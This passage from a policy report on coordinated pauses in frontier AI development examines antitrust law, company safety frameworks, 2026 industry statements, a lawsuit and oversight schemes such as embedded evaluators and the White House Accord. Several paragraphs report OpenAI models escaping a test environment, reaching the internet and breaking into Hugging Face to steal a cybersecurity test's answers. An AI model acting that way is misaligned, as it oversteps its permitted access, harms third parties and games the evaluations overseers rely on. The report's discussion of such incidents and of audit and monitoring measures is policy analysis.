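| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Yes, if the government approves it for national defence | Yes, as a defence in court |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Not unless Congress amends it | No, though it can limit damages |
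| State authorisation | Possibly, under state supervision | Yes, under federal antitrust law |
| New federal exemption | Yes, if Congress includes pauses | Yes, if the companies meet its conditions |

To get a business review letter, developers describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. The Department can say that it has no present intention of suing, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. It can also change its mind later. Felstead suspects that companies have avoided this route because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that reviews often take months, which is too long for an urgent problem. The delay matters less here, because A, B, C and D could submit their contract before any model fails.

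New guidelines would reach more companies. The 2000 guidelines presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the participants had no more than 20% of the market. A separate test for research collaborations required at least three comparable research efforts outside the group. A pause by all the leading developers would probably fail both tests, and ICLE notes that the 20% rule never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on this in July. Just Security reported in August that they had issued no guidance on AI security, and in November antitrust specialists were still asking for some.

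The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, used the inquiry to ask for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. But it approvingly quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would exclude "naked agreements" on output from any safe harbour. Such guidelines would protect joint testing, and possibly A's warning to the others, but perhaps not the pause. The FTC may not be very receptive either. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

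Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would give much stronger protection. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under those agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A pause over a model that can help make biological weapons might well qualify. But the government has to find that no approach less harmful to competition would work, and the present administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

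The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1993) requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The subscribers in the example could then recover $60 million instead of $180 million. The Act would probably cover joint work on dangerous capabilities tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products and most restrictions on members' other research, so it would cover neither C's withdrawal of its model nor B's halted training run. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes an amendment to allow pauses that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

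Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments can authorise safety coordination despite federal antitrust law. They rely on a doctrine the Supreme Court established in 1943, which protects private conduct if a state has a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the result. In 2015 the Court refused to protect North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, because the state was not supervising it. A state that approved a pausing agreement would therefore also have to supervise it, using officials who could judge whether a pause was justified.

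The most direct route is a July 2026 bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. As Just Security explains, it would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. The risks include help with biological weapons, so A's failed test would be covered. The House Rules Committee (2026) published an earlier text in June that covers limits on the "use" of AI as well as on its training and release. Similar wording in the final law would let C restrict access to the model it already sells.

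The bill would also require developers to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and, if sued, to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. D could therefore lose its protection over an email in which one of its executives welcomed the chance to catch up. Boycotts would remain illegal, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), one of the sponsors. That could be a problem for Alaga and Schuett's idea of having cloud providers cut off developers that ignore a pause, if the providers agreed to do it together.

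The House version went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. None of these American routes would protect the developers from the European Commission.

### Whether to grant an exemption

Supporters of an exemption point to cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year. Just Security argues that AI needs one too, and cites testimony from Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation of their models.

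This is good evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation, although it comes from an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption. The article's authors had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised on the bill and supports it. The cybersecurity exemption is a better precedent for A's warning than for the pause, because it covers sharing information and helping others deal with threats but does not let competitors agree to stop selling their products.

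Opponents of an antitrust exemption think existing law leaves enough room for safety coordination or fear that companies would abuse an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already do more safety work together than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow the release of new capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

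The claim that existing law is enough is more convincing for joint testing than for a pausing agreement. Several panellists trusted courts to separate genuine safety work from collusion under the rule of reason, but a court might condemn a pausing agreement without applying that rule. Another panellist thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Agency guidance could not change that precedent.

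The fear of abuse is harder to dismiss, because a leading company could already stage a failed test to make its competitors pause, and an exemption might make it harder for its customers to sue. The July bill addresses this by making the companies prove their good faith and letting the Justice Department ask a court to stop them. But without an agreed danger threshold, a judge would struggle to tell a genuine failure from a staged one.

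A legal duty to pause would avoid much of this dispute, because a regulator would decide when companies had to stop. One of the Chamber's panellists preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves. Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

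## What developers and governments did, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, no group of frontier developers had publicly signed a pausing agreement, and neither the United States nor the European Union had required companies to pause whenever a competitor's model failed a test. Developers and governments had tried weaker measures, some of which resemble parts of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The table compares these measures, along with two proposals from November 2026.

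| Measure | What triggers it? | Does it bind rivals? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | The company's own evaluations | No | Mostly the company itself |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets | No | Nobody |
| US limits on new models, 2026 | Officials' findings about capabilities | Yes, in at least one case | The US government |
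| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Security incidents | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | No particular event | No | Anthropic |
| White House Accord, 2026 | It contains no pause | No | Nobody |
| EU powers, from August 2026 | The Commission's own assessment | Only one company at a time | The European Commission |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Risk assessments and limits on speed | Yes, if a legislature adopts it | The government |
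| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | A measure of general ability | Yes, if the labs agree | Undecided |

The GovAI paper clearly influenced legal scholars, since Felstead's analysis examines each of its four versions. There is much less evidence that it influenced companies or governments, and the resemblance between their actions and its proposal does not show that it did. Anthropic published its first pause commitment in the same month as the paper, so both probably drew on ideas already circulating among people who worked on evaluations. When Amodei recalled the pause proposals of 2023 in his September 2026 essay, he linked to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Companies rarely credit the papers that shape their policies, so influence remains possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

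### Promises by individual companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three policies, a company's own evaluations determine which safeguards its models need, so a bad result could lead to a pause only at that company.

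OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the opposite of a coordinated pause.

Dangerous capabilities did not necessarily lead to a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. It released the model with stronger security and filters that it had prepared in advance. This is arguably how such a policy should work, because a developer with adequate safeguards ready has no reason to pause. But Anthropic judged its own safeguards, and its competitors had no say in the decision.

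At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, so this promise reached further than most later ones. But a failed test at one company did not oblige the other 15 to do anything, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise.

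The Frontier Model Forum did not publicly adopt Alaga and Schuett's idea of making pauses a condition of membership. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement could cover one developer's warning to the others, but not the pause that the proposal calls for next. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that the industry still had no agreed thresholds and no body with the standing to call a pause.

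California gave these company policies some legal force in 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and lets the state fine a developer that violates its own framework. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

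Companies can easily change such promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry needed. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Alaga and Schuett started from the same problem, but Anthropic responded by weakening its own commitment before its rivals were bound to pause.

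### From a pause mechanism to pacing

Four months later, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic published an essay calling for a mechanism that would let frontier developers slow down or temporarily pause together, and verify that the others had done so. The Next Web reported that this would require an agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs", with rules on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. These rules are close to Alaga and Schuett's danger threshold, safety threshold and mutual auditor. A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

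The trigger was different, though, because Anthropic was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster and faster. The company reported that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. A biological weapons test measures what one finished or partly trained model can do, but self-improvement may take place over many models, so it is harder to say which result should make every developer pause.

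On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development.

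The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

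On 12 September, Amodei set out a plan in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By pacing, Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming that companies have done so. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coordinated pausing would stop work completely after a rare event, while pacing would slow it continuously, even if no model failed a test.

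Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident as one of his reasons. He thought every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them, which is very close to the reasoning behind coordinated pausing. But the step that would have bound his competitors was the one that raised antitrust problems. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least permit them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

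Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the proposals the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Alaga and Schuett had advised developers to make commitments independently and not to encourage others to pause, but the companies had now done much of what the two had warned against.

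### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States and are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

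According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It relies on press reports and executives' public statements to describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

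The case is cleverly built, but the statements are less definite than the plaintiffs suggest. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, so a court could read his essay as a request to change the law, which antitrust law generally permits. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Altman made his comment after supporting a "federal framework" of safety requirements, and he may have meant that OpenAI could start on safety work rather than a joint slowdown. Lehane's confirmation could be more damaging, depending on what the companies had discussed in those weeks.

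The plaintiffs would also have to show harm. They sued six days after the essay, which said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. Both facts make it hard to argue that subscribers had already lost anything, although a threatened loss could be enough for an injunction. In late September the case was still at its first stage, and the court had not ruled on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. If the plaintiffs succeed, executives who support a coordinated pause will have good reason to stop discussing it in public, where outsiders can see what they are proposing.

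### How officials responded

Law360 reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That is much broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. A waiver for conversations would help developer A warn its rivals about a failed test, but developers B, C and D would need the broader exemption before they could agree to stop.

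The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their position from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, had doubted their sincerity. His suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption would let the companies write the limits themselves. But a company can consistently ask for both regulation and permission to agree on development limits. It could want every competitor to slow down, prefer a law, and ask for an exemption in case Congress does not pass one. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.

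### Pauses at one company

Axios reported that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training a second time.

These pauses came closer to the GovAI procedure than anything developers had done before. The July breach happened during a dangerous capabilities evaluation, although the models' behaviour, rather than their score, alarmed OpenAI. The company published an account of what had happened, restricted the research model and worked on its controls. But nothing obliged Anthropic, Google or Meta to stop training similar models. The developer at fault paused voluntarily, without the coordination that Alaga and Schuett wanted to add.

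The breach also shows how unclear a danger threshold can be in practice. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached "critical" risk under its safety policy. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have crossed that line. As of Nolan's late-July article, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. If experts cannot tell whether one company has reached its own threshold, four competitors would find it even harder to agree that A had reached a shared one.

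In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Smaller research continued, which left open one of the loopholes that worried Alaga and Schuett. A developer can improve its methods on small models and apply them at full scale later. Competitors could follow Anthropic's example but were not required to.

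### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, resembles the mutual auditor. A team from an organisation such as METR would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

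This access could let evaluators inside a developer see whether a training run had really stopped, which would be hard for an auditor who only tests models. But the evaluators' role is to observe and report, while a mutual auditor could also order a pause and decide when it ended. If METR found a dangerous capability in Anthropic's model, it would have no authority to make OpenAI pause.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators could restrain Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them might soon apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's investors paid them equally well, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf also quotes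 another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a strong argument against treating embedded evaluators as enforcement, but a weaker one against using them as a source of information, since even an evaluator without power can make it harder to hide a violation.

On 29 September, six companies promised something similar in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

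- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. None of the four layers requires a company to pause or to tell its competitors to pause.

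In December the six companies each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company hires its own auditor, it can also look for a lenient one, as critics of the GovAI paper feared.

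As a vice chair of the government's AI task force, Ferguson attended the meeting that produced these deadlines. The FTC therefore seems comfortable with competitors agreeing to hire auditors, even though its chair distrusts their request to agree on limits. This fits the legal distinction between shared testing and a shared promise to stop. Ferguson's presence would not, however, protect the companies from private lawsuits.

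### Governments that can stop a model

The closest match to coordinated pausing came from the US government, under rules that had little to do with the GovAI proposal. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The administration then began restricting new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials later decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and forced OpenAI to delay the model's full release and restrict access to it.

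In this case, a finding about one developer's models led to limits on a competitor's models, and the government could enforce them. Officials decided whether the models were "similar", a question Alaga and Schuett had left open. They did this with few rules and little transparency, so other developers could not easily predict who would be restricted next. The restrictions covered release and access but not training. GPT-5.6 and an unreleased research model later broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which limits on public access could not have prevented.

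The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If A's model failed a test, the Commission could act against A and investigate B and C too. But it would need a case against each company, because the Act does not treat one company's failure as a reason for all to stop. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's exemption for research puts internal testing outside the Commission's powers.

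A fine of 3% of annual revenue would not deter B in the earlier example. B has annual revenue of $10 billion, so it would pay at most $300 million, while ignoring the pause would gain it $1.5 billion. Losing access to European customers could cost B much more than the fine.

### The November proposals

In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, he outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely, and pace progress at the frontier overall. Like Alaga and Schuett's legal requirement, it would apply to every frontier developer and make outside scrutiny compulsory.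 Amodei still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Unlike a pause, a speed limit would apply before any model fails, so C would not suddenly have to withdraw a product because of A's test. But it would also constrain companies whose models had shown no danger, which makes it harder to justify to them. Neither version looked close to becoming law. Duball reported after the Accord that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

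On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Of the 2026 proposals, this is the closest to a pausing agreement, and it would carry similar antitrust risks if the companies adopted it without legal protection. Since every model would face the same limit, nobody would have to decide whether B's model was similar enough to A's.

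That depends on finding a good measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But further training can make a model better at long tasks without improving its predictions of text, so a lab could stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous. Even an accurate measure of general ability would not replace dangerous capabilities evaluations. A's model failed because it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it might do that while well below the limit.
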